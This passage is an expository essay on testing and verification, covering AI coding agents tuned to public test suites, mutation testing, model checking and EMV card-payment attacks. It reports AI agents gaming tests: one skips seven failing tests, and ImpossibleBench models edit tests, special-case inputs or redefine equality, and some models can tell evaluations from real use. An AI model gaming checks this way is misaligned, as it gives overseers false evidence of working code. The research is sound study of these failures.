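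The laboratory readings were accurate and reproducible. More tests on the rollers would have produced more passes and lowered the 3/n rule's upper bound on the failure rate, but it was a change of conditions that exposed the discrepancy.

### Software written to pass a public suite

A product can fit its tests too closely even if nobody intends to deceive. AI coding agents, in which a language model writes, runs and revises code, make this more likely because developers often give them a public conformance suite and tell them to continue until every test passes.

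In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of the company's Claude model write a C compiler over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the 100,000-line compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler suites and could build the Linux kernel, though on ordinary PCs it needed the established compiler GCC for one start-up component. An earlier Claude model had produced a compiler that could pass large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Carlini warns that with autonomous development it is easy to "see tests pass and assume the job is done".

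Other programmers soon found faults the suites had missed. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) tested the compiler on rarely used language features, and it handled many of them well. But the compiler accepted many invalid programs, such as ones that did arithmetic on whole records or declared the same variable twice in the same scope. The class B tests in the old Ada suite checked for this kind of fault.

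In *Claude C compiler*, Regehr tested the compiler with YARPGen and Csmith, which generate random valid programs to expose compilers that translate code wrongly. One of the bugs found this way turned a 64-bit calculation into a 32-bit one and mishandled the sign. After 11 fixes by another AI agent, about 200,000 programs from each tool revealed no further wrong translations.

The 3/n rule applies here, at least approximately. For programs like those that Csmith writes, the rate of wrong translations that the test can detect is probably below 1.5 in 100,000. This figure does not apply to programs written by people, or to the missing rejections, since both tools write only valid programs. Once developers have fixed the bugs that a random generator can reach, it also tends to find few new ones, even if many remain elsewhere.

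In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), a longtime compiler developer, writes that several design choices suggest the work was optimised for passing tests rather than for building general abstractions. For example, the compiler apparently does not read the system's header files, which most C programs depend on, and the items its tests need are written directly into its code.

HTML parsers are a second case. Browsers must interpret even badly broken pages in the same way, and the public html5lib-tests suite contains thousands of examples. In Friendly Bit's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, Emil Stenström describes building a Python parser that passes the entire suite. He then measured which lines of code the tests exercised and had the agent delete the rest, reasoning that the tests already covered everything important. One part of the parser shrank from 786 lines to 453 and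 still passed.

Developers usually respond to untested code by writing more tests. Deleting the code instead makes the test suite the specification, because it removes any line that matters only for an untested page. Stenström began to worry about this and had the agent write a fuzzer, a program that generates broken input. The fuzzer broke the parser, the agent fixed each case, and the parser then handled three million generated pages without crashing. That is good evidence against crashes on such pages, but a parser can also misread a page without crashing.

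Passing a suite like this no longer takes much work. *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025) describes a JavaScript version that took four and a half hours to produce and passed 9,200 tests. A full pass used to be indirect evidence that a skilled team had spent a long time on the problem and had probably thought about cases outside the suite. A buyer can no longer infer this when an agent can produce a passing version in an afternoon.

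Kyle Howells then used an agent to make a Swift version. According to ikyle.me's *Porting an HTML5 Parser to Swift*, the agent got the parser to pass 1,763 of the 1,770 tests that check the structure of the parsed page, labelled the other seven "remaining edge cases" and skipped them. Howells struggled to make the agent return to them, so he eventually had a second agent delete the code that skipped them. The first agent then fixed the remaining faults with only 34 more lines of code.

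The Swift parser passed all 1,770 tests, but hundreds of thousands of random documents then revealed one crash, which occurred when it read a table, a list item and another table as the contents of a drop-down menu. Each shorter combination that Howells tried worked, so this fault, like the gate's, depended on a particular sequence. The documents that had crashed Stenström's parser did not crash the Swift one, so two parsers with the same perfect score had different faults left in them.

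### When a model exploits the tests

The wrong total revealed that the agent had skipped seven tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured less obvious shortcuts in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. No solution that follows the instructions can pass, so a model's pass rate is its cheating rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects.

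Some models edited the tests or wrote special cases for the inputs in them. Others redefined equality so that any comparison would succeed. When two tests required different answers to the same input, a model could keep a hidden count of calls and change its answer based on that count. The faulty gate uses the same mechanism, but here it makes the product pass.

These tasks push a model towards cheating, so 76% is not an estimate of how often models cheat in ordinary work. But they show that an agent told to make the tests pass may violate the specification to do so.

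If the product is a language model, it may also react to signs that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from both evaluations and real use and asked them to judge which was which. Given one of each, the best model would have ranked them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people familiar with the material. This ability doesn't prove that models behave differently when tested, but it removes one reason to assume that test results carry over to real use.

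### Hidden and random tests

One remedy is to hide the tests from the models. In *ImpossibleBench*, this reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks, where they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting them read the tests but not edit them prevented only some of the cheating.

Secret tests become less effective with use, because a supplier who can submit a product repeatedly and gets a verdict on each test will gradually learn what the tests demand, even without seeing them. Secrecy also conflicts with the OSI method, which depends on shared test cases. A laboratory could publish the test purposes and keep the particular values secret, for instance by announcing that it will send expired approvals without revealing which ones. That stops a supplier from hard-coding the answers, but it would not have stopped Volkswagen, whose software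 reacted to the general conditions of a test and did not need to know the details.

A supplier can know exactly how the laboratory generates random tests and still not know which ones will come up. If the laboratory draws new tests for each product, the 3/n bound is valid again, even for a product that an agent has tuned against earlier draws. The bound still requires that the product cannot distinguish a test from real use, and that the oracle can judge answers that nobody worked out in advance. The second condition is often easy to meet for an invariant. For example, a program can check any session with the gate by matching each successful run to an unused approval.

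The bound still applies only to the distribution that the laboratory chose, so the choice of test generator matters a great deal. A generator that picks each input by coin flip almost never reaches the fault after 30 refusals. One that picks one of the two inputs and repeats it between 1 and 100 times would reach it in 35% of tests, because half the tests use `run` and 70 of the 100 possible lengths are long enough. Someone writing that generator would have to suspect that repetition matters, but wouldn't need to know the number 30. If the fault were a back door with a secret password, a general suspicion like this would not be enough, and the tester would still have to guess the password.

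## Mutation testing as a measure of what a suite would notice

Chosen tests do not yield a failure rate, but a tester can still measure how good they are at finding faults. The method, called mutation testing, is to plant faults in a program on purpose and count how many of them the suite detects. Each faulty copy is a *mutant*, which differs from the original by one small deliberate change. The procedure has six steps:

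1. Choose the *mutation operators*, which are rules for making small changes. Common ones replace a constant, swap one comparison for another, alter the condition of a branch or delete a statement.
2. Apply each operator wherever it fits, producing one mutant per change.
3. Run the suite on the original program, which has to pass every test.
4. Run the suite on each mutant. The suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails.
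5. Set aside the *equivalent mutants*, which behave exactly like the original on every input.
6. Calculate the *mutation score*, which is the number of detected mutants divided by the number of mutants that are not equivalent.

The fifth step causes the most trouble because no algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, which is a mutant that behaves the same as the original program. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that counts up from 0 and stops when the counter equals 10. A mutant that stops when the counter is at least 10 behaves the same way, because the counter always reaches 10 before it can exceed it. Somebody therefore has to inspect the undetected mutants by hand or make an assumption about them.

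Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant the developers' full suite missed was equivalent. These mutants made up to 35% of the total in one program. The assumption works for comparing parts of a suite with the whole, but it gives the full suite a score of 100% by definition, so it is useless for judging a conformance suite.

The score also depends on whether the tester counts mutants in code that no test runs. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports that the same tests score 26.09% with these mutants in the denominator and 41.38% without them.

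### The gate's twelve mutants

The gate's table has four rows. Each row has two possible wrong outputs and one possible wrong next state, which gives eight wrong-output mutants and four wrong-state mutants. None of the twelve is equivalent to the original.

The three tests *rr*, *aar* and *arr*, which the W-method produces for a gate with no extra states, detect all twelve. Tests expose a wrong output as soon as they use the row that contains it, and a wrong next state one or two inputs later.

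The four tests that a sensible tester might write (*r*, *ar*, *aar* and *arr*) also use every row, but they detect only eleven of the twelve mutants, for a score of 92%. The one they miss is the gate that moves to Approved after refusing a run. An undetected mutant like this shows the tester which test to add, here *rr*, which is often more useful than the score.

A score of 92% overstates how well the four tests check the invariant. Only three of the twelve mutants let a run succeed without an unused approval, and the tests miss one of those three. *STMutants* (2026), which describes a set of mutants for industrial control programs, acknowledges the same limitation, that a mutant counts as detected or undetected however severe the fault is, and suggests weighting the scores in future work.

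The gate that gives way after three refusals passes *rr*, *aar* and *arr*, even though these tests have a perfect mutation score. All twelve mutants have two states, like the original, and none of them counts anything. A perfect score shows that the suite would detect the faults that the chosen operators can produce, but not that it would detect added states or a check that is also missing from the original.

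An operator can also be missing for a much simpler fault. Here, none of the operators changed the starting state. The two tests *aar* and *arrr* also detect all twelve mutants, but both begin with an approval, so a gate that starts in Approved passes them even though its first run succeeds without any approval.

### The two assumptions

Two assumptions from the 1970s connect planted faults with the faults programmers really make. One is that programmers are competent, so their incorrect programs are still close to correct ones. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, use this assumption to look for finite test data such that any program that is correct on the data and is not "pathological" is correct on every input. A program is not pathological, in their sense, if a competent programmer who understood the task wrote it.

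The other assumption is the *coupling effect*. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward observed in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978) that tests that uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones. A suite that detects all the single changes should therefore detect most combinations of them.

Together these assumptions serve as a fault domain, but they are observations about programmers and tests, and nobody has proved them in general. For the gate, the coupling effect holds for *rr*, *aar* and *arr*, which reject every wrong table with two states, however many changes it contains. It fails for *aar* and *arrr*, which detect each of six of the twelve changes separately but miss all six made at once. If the starting state must keep the name Locked, those six changes together produce a gate that starts approved.

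How close a faulty program is to a correct one depends on what the tester mutates. The faulty gate is far from the specification because it has three extra states. But if a correct product already counts refusals to raise an alarm after the third, swapping one branch in its code could produce exactly the faulty gate. A tester who mutates the specification's table, or a reference implementation without an alarm, will never generate this mutant, and under the OSI rules a laboratory has no right to see the product's own code. The competence assumption also doesn't cover a programmer who adds a back door on purpose.

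### How well mutants represent real faults

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) tested the coupling effect on 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, the researchers built pairs of test suites that differed by one test, which exposed the fault. They considered the fault coupled to a mutant if adding this test also raised the number of detected mutants, as it did for 73% of the faults.

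Some of that agreement came from tests that reached more code. Of the 480 added tests, 222 ran statements that the suite had not run before, and 94% of those tests also detected new mutants, compared with 59% of the 258 that ran no new statements.

The researchers then examined the 95 faults without a coupled mutant. Better operators could have represented 32 of them, but for the other 63, or 17% of all the faults, they found no suitable operator. Most of the 63 were wrong algorithms. Seven were code that should not have been there, such as a branch for a special case. The faulty gate's extra branch is this kind of fault. An operator that makes small changes to correct code is unlikely to add such a branch.

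Just and colleagues also found that automatically generated suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that this comparison ignored suite size. A suite with more tests tends to detect more mutants and more real faults, so mutation scores and fault detection could rise together even if mutants barely resembled real faults.

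Papadakis and colleagues drew thousands of random test suites for each of 231 faults in Java programs and 68 in C programs. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection lay between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite sizes were mixed, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 among suites of equal size. One reason is that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved much like the fault, so the score mostly reflected irrelevant mutants.

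Very high scores still helped. Among equally large suites, choosing the top tenth by mutation score raised the chance of detecting the fault by an average of 11% for the Java faults and 46% for the C faults. These averages exclude 93 Java faults and 9 C faults for which the researchers found no significant improvement. Both results are compatible with using mutants to improve a suite, but neither supports reading a score of 80% as a prediction that the suite will find 80% of real faults.

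Code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests run, is a more common measure. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random suites from the tests of five large Java programs and compared their coverage with the share of mutants they detected. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation was low to moderate. For one program, a library for handling dates, fixing the number of tests lowered the correlation from at least 0.80 to almost zero. Stricter kinds of coverage did hardly any better than statement coverage. The study used mutants to represent faults, so the doubts about how realistic mutants are apply here too. But coverage falls short because a test can run a line without checking what the line does, just as the four sensible tests use the row for a refused run without checking where it leads.

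In the most recent large study, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, the models whose tests had higher mutation scores also found more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model settings. Among suites from the same model, the correlation was weak. The number of tests made little difference, possibly because each suite covered a single method, whereas the earlier studies drew tests at random from a whole project. A mutation score could therefore help a laboratory choose a model to write its tests, but it is a poor guide for choosing between two suites from that model.

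Zhao and colleagues consider mutation testing inapplicable when the code is already faulty, because the suite has to pass on the original and a tester would have to remove the tests that expose the existing bug. Language models can also copy a bug into a test. In one case, a faulty method wrongly reported that two pieces of text with the same content were different, and a model wrote a test requiring that answer. A model that read the faulty gate's code could write a test that requires "done" on the fourth run. For a conformance suite, it is therefore safer to make the mutants from a reference implementation that people have checked independently, and to take the expected answers from the standard.

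### Use at Google and Meta

Google has used mutation testing since 2014, mostly without calculating scores. When a developer submits a change for review, the system mutates the changed lines that tests already run, makes at most one mutant per line, and shows the developer and reviewers up to seven undetected mutants per file. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) studied nearly 15 million of these mutants. As reviewers and developers saw mutants in a file more often, later changes to it came with more test code and fewer new mutants went undetected. Projects chose whether to take part, so this was not a randomised experiment, but the researchers tested and rejected several other explanations, including larger changes.

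They also asked whether mutants could have pointed developers to 1,502 high-priority bugs. For 1,043 of these, or 70%, the tests in place before the fix would have missed at least one mutant that the tests added with the fix would have caught. A developer would still have had to notice the mutant and write the right test, so this does not show that mutation testing would have prevented 70% of the bugs.

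The researchers examined 50 of the remaining 459 bugs and found no obvious mutation operator for 23. Petrović and colleagues consider bugs in higher-level specifications or protocols to be outside the scope of mutation testing, because it assesses whether the code implements an algorithm correctly, not whether the algorithm is the right one. A conformance suite with a perfect mutation score can likewise enforce a standard that lacks a necessary check.

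Meta uses language models to generate mutants that target a particular concern, such as privacy. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives a model some code, its existing tests and an earlier privacy fault, and has it write a version of the code with a similar fault. The system keeps only mutants that the existing tests miss. It uses a second prompt to check whether the mutant is equivalent to the original and, if it isn't, a third to generate a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

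From 10,795 classes (units of code), the system produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. A quarter of these were identical to the original, and the model judged 4,660 to be different. These led to 571 new tests, each catching a planted fault that every existing test had missed. Nearly half of the new tests ran no new lines, so a tool that measured only coverage would have discarded them.

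Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but considered only 36% definitely or possibly related to privacy. The model had been asked for privacy faults but often produced ordinary ones. In 93 of 381 mutants the researchers inspected, it had only added a comment. One of these comments described a bug caused by "not checking if the user is inactivated". Anyone who asks a model for faults in a safety check therefore needs to confirm that each mutant breaks the check.

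Other work also uses language models to generate more varied faults. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) argues that fixed mutation operators often miss the diversity of real faults. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes a system in which language models alternately strengthen the tests and write new mutants, and reports that the system outperformed earlier tools on real defects.

### Mutants for a safety invariant

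Standard mutation operators can easily leave out the most important fault in a check, which is a missing refusal. Many checks have the form "if there is no approval, return a refusal". Just and colleagues found that tools which delete statements usually leave "return" statements alone, because removing them can stop a program from compiling, and Google's tool had the same gap. A tool may instead reverse the condition, so that the check refuses approved payments and allows unapproved ones. A single test with an approved payment detects that mutant, even if the suite never tries an unapproved one. A suite can therefore score highly on a check's code without testing refusals.

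A better approach is to start from the invariant and list the ways a product could violate it. For a payment gate, the mutants might be:

| Mutant | What it does | What a test needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Check deleted | Makes every payment | An unapproved request |
| Check after the action | Makes the payment, then checks and replies "refused" | An unapproved request and a view of the payment system |
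| Fails open | Makes the payment if it cannot read the record of approvals | An unapproved request while the record is unavailable |
| Second path | Lets an administrator's console pay without the gate | An unapproved request from the console and a view of the payment system |
| Approval not used up | Allows any number of payments for one approval | Two requests after one approval |
| Gives way | Makes the payment on the fourth request after three refusals | Four unapproved requests in a row |

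If the tester sees only the gate's replies, the tests *rr*, *aar* and *arr* detect two of these six mutants, the deleted check and the reusable approval. The same tests detected all twelve mutants of the table. If the tester also watches the payment system, they detect a third, the payment made before the check. The other three mutants require new tests.

The second mutant in the list gives the same replies as the original, so a tester who sees only the replies could easily mistake it for an equivalent mutant. Discarding it would raise the score by excluding a real violation. To prevent this, whoever designs a mutant should supply a trace in which it violates the invariant, recorded on every relevant channel. The trace proves that the mutant is not equivalent, and if the laboratory's equipment cannot reproduce the violation, the suite cannot observe the fault.

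Each mutant also needs narrower versions. Deleting a check everywhere produces a fault that almost any negative test will detect. A suite can detect that fault and still miss a much narrower one, like that of the phones that skipped the authentication check only for one unusual header value. Known flaws are a good source of such mutants. Based on the libssh flaw, for example, a tester could make a server accept, one at a time, each message that only a server should send. For an access-control policy, the tester could delete a rule that denies access, give a role one permission too many, or allow by default whatever the policy does not mention.

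Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?*, found that hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones, whereas faults produced by mutation operators were similar to real ones. A low score on hand-designed mutants may therefore understate how well a suite finds ordinary mistakes. However, hard-to-detect faults are the more relevant test for an invariant that somebody may try to break.

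A high score can mislead if the same people write the mutants and the tests, since they will probably overlook the same paths in both. It is better for a second team to write the mutants and keep them from the suite's designers until the suite is finished. Even then, the result depends on details the second team chose. For example, a suite that detects the last mutant in the table by sending four requests in a row will still pass a gate that allows a request after refusing thirty.

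## Model checking, and the distance between model and product

An engineer who can see how a gate works inside does not have to guess whether it gives way after three refusals or thirty. *Model checking* is an automatic search of all reachable states of a model for a violation of a stated property. The model lists the states in which a system can start and the steps it can take from each state. For an invariant, the search works like this:

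1. Check the invariant in every start state. Put these states in a queue and in a set of visited states.
2. Take the next state from the queue and work out every state that the system can reach from it in one step.
3. For each of these successors that is not yet in the visited set, check the invariant, note which state led there, and add the successor to the queue and the set.
4. If the invariant is false in some state, follow the notes back to a start state and print the path as a *counterexample*, a concrete trace that violates the property.
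5. Otherwise repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

If the queue empties without a violation, the invariant holds in every state the model can reach, after inputs of any length. Because the search visits states nearer the initial state first, any counterexample it prints is as short as possible.

The faulty gate has five states and two inputs, so the checker has only ten transitions to examine. From the start state, with the counter at zero, `approve` leads to Approved and `run` leads to the state with the counter at one. Neither input leads from Approved to a new state. Two more refusals bring the search to the state with the counter at three, where the gate would return "done" for a run without an unused approval. The checker stops there, after eight transitions.

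Unlike the W-method, the checker does not require an assumed limit on the number of states, and searching deeper takes little extra computation. If the gate failed after 100 refusals, the case that made a complete test suite impractical, the checker would have only 204 transitions to examine. A back door with an eight-character password would add a few hundred more.

The checker has this advantage only if the model includes the counter or the back door. A model written from the gate's specification has two states and four transitions, and the checker finds no violation in it. That result is correct for the specified gate but doesn't apply to the faulty product.

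### Loops and fairness

Checking a liveness property requires a different search. In a model with finitely many states, an infinite execution must repeat some of them. The checker therefore looks for a lasso, a path from a start state into a loop in which the good event never occurs.

The correct gate can violate the requirement that a run eventually succeeds after every approval. This happens if somebody keeps sending `approve` forever, because the gate then stays in Approved, or if nobody sends anything. The engineer excludes such executions by adding *fairness* assumptions. Weak fairness means that a step that remains possible forever must eventually happen. A run is always possible in Approved, so under weak fairness one eventually occurs, and the requirement holds.

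If the gate can pay only while an unreliable network is up, weak fairness is not enough, because the payment step keeps becoming impossible. Strong fairness requires a step to happen eventually if it becomes possible again and again. Both kinds of fairness are assumptions about customers, networks or schedulers, and the engineer has to justify them separately. If the network can stay down forever, a proof that assumes otherwise does not show that customers get their money.

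### State explosion and small instances

The number of states usually grows much faster than the model's text. MongoDB, a database company, has a model of how three servers agree on which writes are permanent. The model is written in TLA+, a specification language, and checked with TLC, the model checker most often used with it. *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) reports that a few changes to make the model more realistic raised the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the checking time from 2 seconds to 14 minutes.

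Even the larger figure covers only a *bounded instance*, with three servers, at most three election terms and logs of up to three entries. The check does not rule out a fault that occurs only with a fourth server or a fourth log entry.

Engineers often reply that most faults already show up in some small instance, an idea that Daniel Jackson, who designed the modelling language Alloy, calls the small scope hypothesis. One fault in Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) fits this well. CCF keeps copies of a ledger on several machines, which elect a leader. While operators are replacing machines, a new leader needs a majority of the old group and a majority of the new one. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, found that the code instead counted votes across both groups together.

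The fault can produce two leaders with only five machines. Suppose a group of machines 3, 4 and 5 is replacing a group of machines 1, 2 and 3. Machines 3, 4 and 5 can elect a leader with three of the five votes. If machines 1 and 2 have not received the change, they can elect a second leader with two of the old group's three votes. In practice, the fault did no harm because CCF's operators had changed one machine at a time.

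The hypothesis is an observation about typical faults, and faults that depend on a counter are an obvious exception. If an engineer limits a model to ten requests to save time, the checker will miss a gate that lets a request through after refusing thirty. The engineer again has to guess how deep to search.

*Cutoff theorems* give a firmer answer for some systems. Under such a theorem, if all instances up to a certain size are correct, larger ones are too. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved such results in 1995 for identical processes that pass a token around a ring. For several common kinds of property, checking rings of a few processes is enough. But Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen had shown in 1986 that no algorithm can decide correctness at every size for all families of systems. Engineers without a cutoff theorem for their system usually choose bounds by how much their computers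 can search.

Microsoft's engineers found the voting fault by running TLC for 48 hours on a 128-core machine. Such searches were too slow for routine use, so they also ran *simulations*, which follow random paths through the model for a fixed time. They made failures less likely in these runs so that the simulated system would get further. Simulation is a form of testing applied to the model instead of the product, and it found several faults quickly, but it gives no guarantee about the paths it did not take.

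### When the standard is wrong

EMV, the worldwide standard for chip-card payments, shows what a model can reveal even when nobody compares the model with a product's code. In *The EMV Standard*, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2020) modelled EMV in Tamarin, a tool for verifying security protocols. The standard runs to more than 2,000 pages, and describing and modelling it took over six months of full-time work. They used logs of more than 30 real transactions to resolve unclear passages.

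The model includes a card, a payment terminal and a bank. An attacker can read, block, change and insert messages between the card and the terminal, but cannot interfere with the link to the bank. Tamarin symbolically analyzes any number of simultaneous transactions, so the results are not limited to a small instance. The tradeoff is that the model treats encryption as unbreakable and random numbers as unpredictable.

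Basin and colleagues examined 40 configurations, 24 for inserted cards and 16 for contactless ones. They checked that the bank never declines a payment the terminal has accepted, and that the terminal and the bank each agree with the card on the transaction's details. They also checked that each configuration could complete an honest payment. This matters because a model in which no payment can happen satisfies every safety property.

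Only three of the configurations for inserted cards satisfied all these requirements. For contactless cards, three of Visa's four configurations failed. In the most serious case, the card sends the terminal two bytes that determine how to verify the cardholder. No cryptographic check protects these bytes, so neither the terminal nor the bank can detect changes to them.

An attacker with a stolen card needs two phones, one near the card and one at the terminal, to relay the messages and change two bits. The first change removes the request for a PIN. The second falsely indicates to the terminal that the customer has already confirmed their identity on a phone, for example with a fingerprint. Tamarin's analysis of this configuration took 90 seconds. The researchers wrote an Android app to carry out the attack and used it with their own cards in real shops, including for a payment of about $190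 without a PIN.

A terminal that accepts the altered message is following the standard, so a conformance suite would pass it. The standard already included the remedy as an option for special-purpose terminals. Terminals would have to request a digital signature from the card for every transaction and verify it. To prevent a separate attack on offline payments, they would also have to send every payment to the bank for approval. Basin and colleagues verified these changes in Tamarin and noted that only the terminal software would need updating. None of the more than ten terminals they tried in shops used the secure configuration.

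### Attacks outside the model

The same model misses a PIN bypass that Galloway and Yunusov had already demonstrated on real Visa cards. Their attack also changes a message from the terminal to the card. EMV's general rules, which the model follows, protect this message with a cryptographic code. Visa's own version of the code did not protect it, at least on the cards they tested.

An earlier model by de Ruiter and Poll had missed a different PIN bypass because the terminal in the model always chose the same way of checking the PIN. Criminals are believed to have stolen about 600,000 euros using that bypass.

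The 2020 analysis had found Mastercard's most common contactless configuration secure. In *Card Brand Mixup Attack*, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2021) then showed that an attacker could make a terminal treat a Mastercard as a Visa card and use the Visa attack on it. They paid more than $400 this way with a Maestro debit card. They extended the model to verify fixes, and Mastercard blocked the attack in its network.

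Two years later, *Inducing Authentication Failures to Bypass Credit Card PINs* (Basin, Schaller and Toro-Pozo, 2023) described an attack on Mastercard that did not involve Visa. The terminal uses a number supplied by the card to look up the key for checking the card's certificate. If the terminal has no key with that number, the standard allows it to skip the offline checks and continue. An attacker can therefore send an invalid number and delete PIN entry from the card's list of verification methods. The researchers bypassed the PIN in nine real payments of up to 500 Swiss francs.

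The earlier proof was correct, but its model contained only terminals that reject a payment when these checks fail. According to Basin and colleagues, formal analyses typically assume that a failed cryptographic check ends the transaction. When they added a rule that let the terminal continue, along with some minor changes, Tamarin found the attack. The fixes from 2021 did not prevent it because they relied on the checks that the terminal now skipped.

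EMV recommends a terminal setting that would have blocked the attack, but none of the terminals in the study appeared to use it. A conformance test cannot fail a product for ignoring a recommendation, as with the phones that reported their capabilities too early. Readers of a verified result therefore need to know which failures the model allows as well as which properties hold.

Intel had a similar experience with assumptions about a component's surroundings. *Industrial Use of TLA+*, a page on Lamport's website, describes a processor design that Intel's engineers partly verified before writing the detailed hardware description. In the areas they had verified, only one fault in the internal design reached the finished chips. According to the page, the cause was an unfounded claim that the circuit would never interact with certain protocols.

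### Checking real traces against the model

A company with access to a product's code can look for such differences directly. In *trace validation*, engineers add logging to the product, run it, and use a model checker to determine whether the model, acting as the oracle, allows the recorded sequence of states. With a model of the correct gate, the check would reject the trace in which four runs produce three refusals and a "done", but it would accept every trace in which nobody sent four runs in a row.

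MongoDB's first attempt failed. Two engineers spent ten weeks trying to check traces from the database server against the TLA+ model of permanent writes. They had hoped to cover hundreds of existing tests but checked traces from only six, and Davis and colleagues reported that one passed. They identified several causes:

- The server runs many operations at once, and recording a consistent picture of its state took about a month of work.
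- The model changed leaders in a single step, whereas the real server can briefly have two.
- The model described how newly added servers should behave, and the engineers already knew that the code behaved differently. In one trace this difference appeared after four steps, which left the remaining 2,683 unchecked.

The MongoDB engineers rewrote or added 252 of the model's 345 lines, which made checking it much slower. A more detailed model is easier to compare with the code but harder to search. The engineers also worried that their script for converting logs into model states might hide real faults. They stopped because they expected each further model to take nearly as much work as the first. Davis (2025) concluded in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* that they should have fixed every discrepancy at once, in either the model or the code, and modelled events that are easy to observe, such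 as network messages.

Microsoft's engineers succeeded with CCF, which has 63,000 lines of C++. They had a test driver that could run several nodes in a fixed order under a single clock, and they needed to add only 15 log statements. Getting most traces to pass still took about two months of an engineer's time, partly because they had to improve TLC. A second, simpler model took about a week. Their modelling and validation revealed six serious bugs in how the machines reach agreement, five affecting safety and one affecting liveness, before any of them affected customers.

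One bug allowed a machine, under certain conditions, to delete log entries that it needed to preserve permanent transactions. The bug had already occurred during existing tests, but they passed because their assertions were too weak. Trace validation exposed it by comparing the whole trace with the model, while the tests checked only selected points.

In another bug, the code lacked a check that a leader must make before it treats an entry as permanent. The engineers added a test that reproduced the fault and wrote a fix that passed every test. Months later, they made the model match the code more closely, and simulation showed that the fix itself violated safety.

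Howard and colleagues also found that searching the model reached about 100 million states, while tests of the code reached at most about 10,000. The comparison favours the model because its states leave out most of the code's detail, but it helps explain why tests missed so much.

*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) warns that trace validation does not formally guarantee that a product is correct, even if engineers have verified the model extensively. Trace validation checks only the executions that engineers record, and only what the logging code writes down about them.

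If the log omits some variables, TLC can look for values that would make the trace legal. This makes logging easier, but MongoDB's engineers feared that it would make the check too permissive. For example, if the gate's log omitted approvals, TLC could fill one in just before the fourth run, even if none had arrived.

### Amazon's experience

Engineers at Amazon Web Services began using TLA+ in 2011, mainly to find design errors before they reached customers. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, a 2015 article, describes the use of TLA+ on ten large systems. The engineer who had designed the replication mechanism for the database DynamoDB learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed model in a couple of weeks. TLC then found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose customers' data. The shortest sequence had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews, fault-injection tests and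 long stress tests had all missed the bug.

Amazon's code repositories contained more than 100 TLA+ models by 2023 (AWS slides, 2023), but many engineers found TLA+ difficult. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) explains that this led Amazon to P, a language in which programmers describe a system as state machines that exchange messages. When Amazon's storage service S3 began to guarantee that customers always read the latest version of their data, a team used P to check the design. In 2023, Amazon added PObserve, a tool that checks logs from tests and live services against P models. Live logs include situations that no tester chose, but a violation that appears only there may already have affected a customer.

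Some failures do not fit such models. A brief slowdown can make customers' programs time out and repeat their requests, and the extra load keeps the service slow long after the original cause has gone. The service still answers eventually, so it may violate neither a safety nor a liveness property in the model. Brooker and Desai report that Amazon increasingly simulates load and timing to study this behaviour.

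Engineers who promoted these methods inside Amazon wrote both accounts, and neither compares similar projects with and without the methods. The accounts are good evidence that model checking finds serious faults that extensive testing has missed. They are weaker evidence about how often it is worth doing, which makes MongoDB's account of its abandoned project useful.

### From counterexamples to tests

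A counterexample in a model may come from a fault in the product or a mistake in the model, and a test can often settle which. When Microsoft's engineers compared CCF's traces with the model, they noticed the code could lower a counter that the model left unchanged. They changed one line of the model to match the code, and simulation produced a counterexample with 34 states. An engineer translated it by hand into a 150-line test, which confirmed that the real program could wrongly treat an entry as permanent. The test can remain in the suite to catch the fault if it returns.

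Engineers can also generate tests from a model that has no known faults. Each path through the model supplies the inputs and the expected answers, and the product fails the test if it cannot follow the path. MongoDB tried this on software that merges conflicting changes from mobile devices. The company was rewriting the software in a second programming language, and one engineer translated about 1,000 lines of the merging code into TLA+ in two weeks. TLC, the TLA+ model checker, crashed while checking the model because of an endless recursion that was also in the original code.

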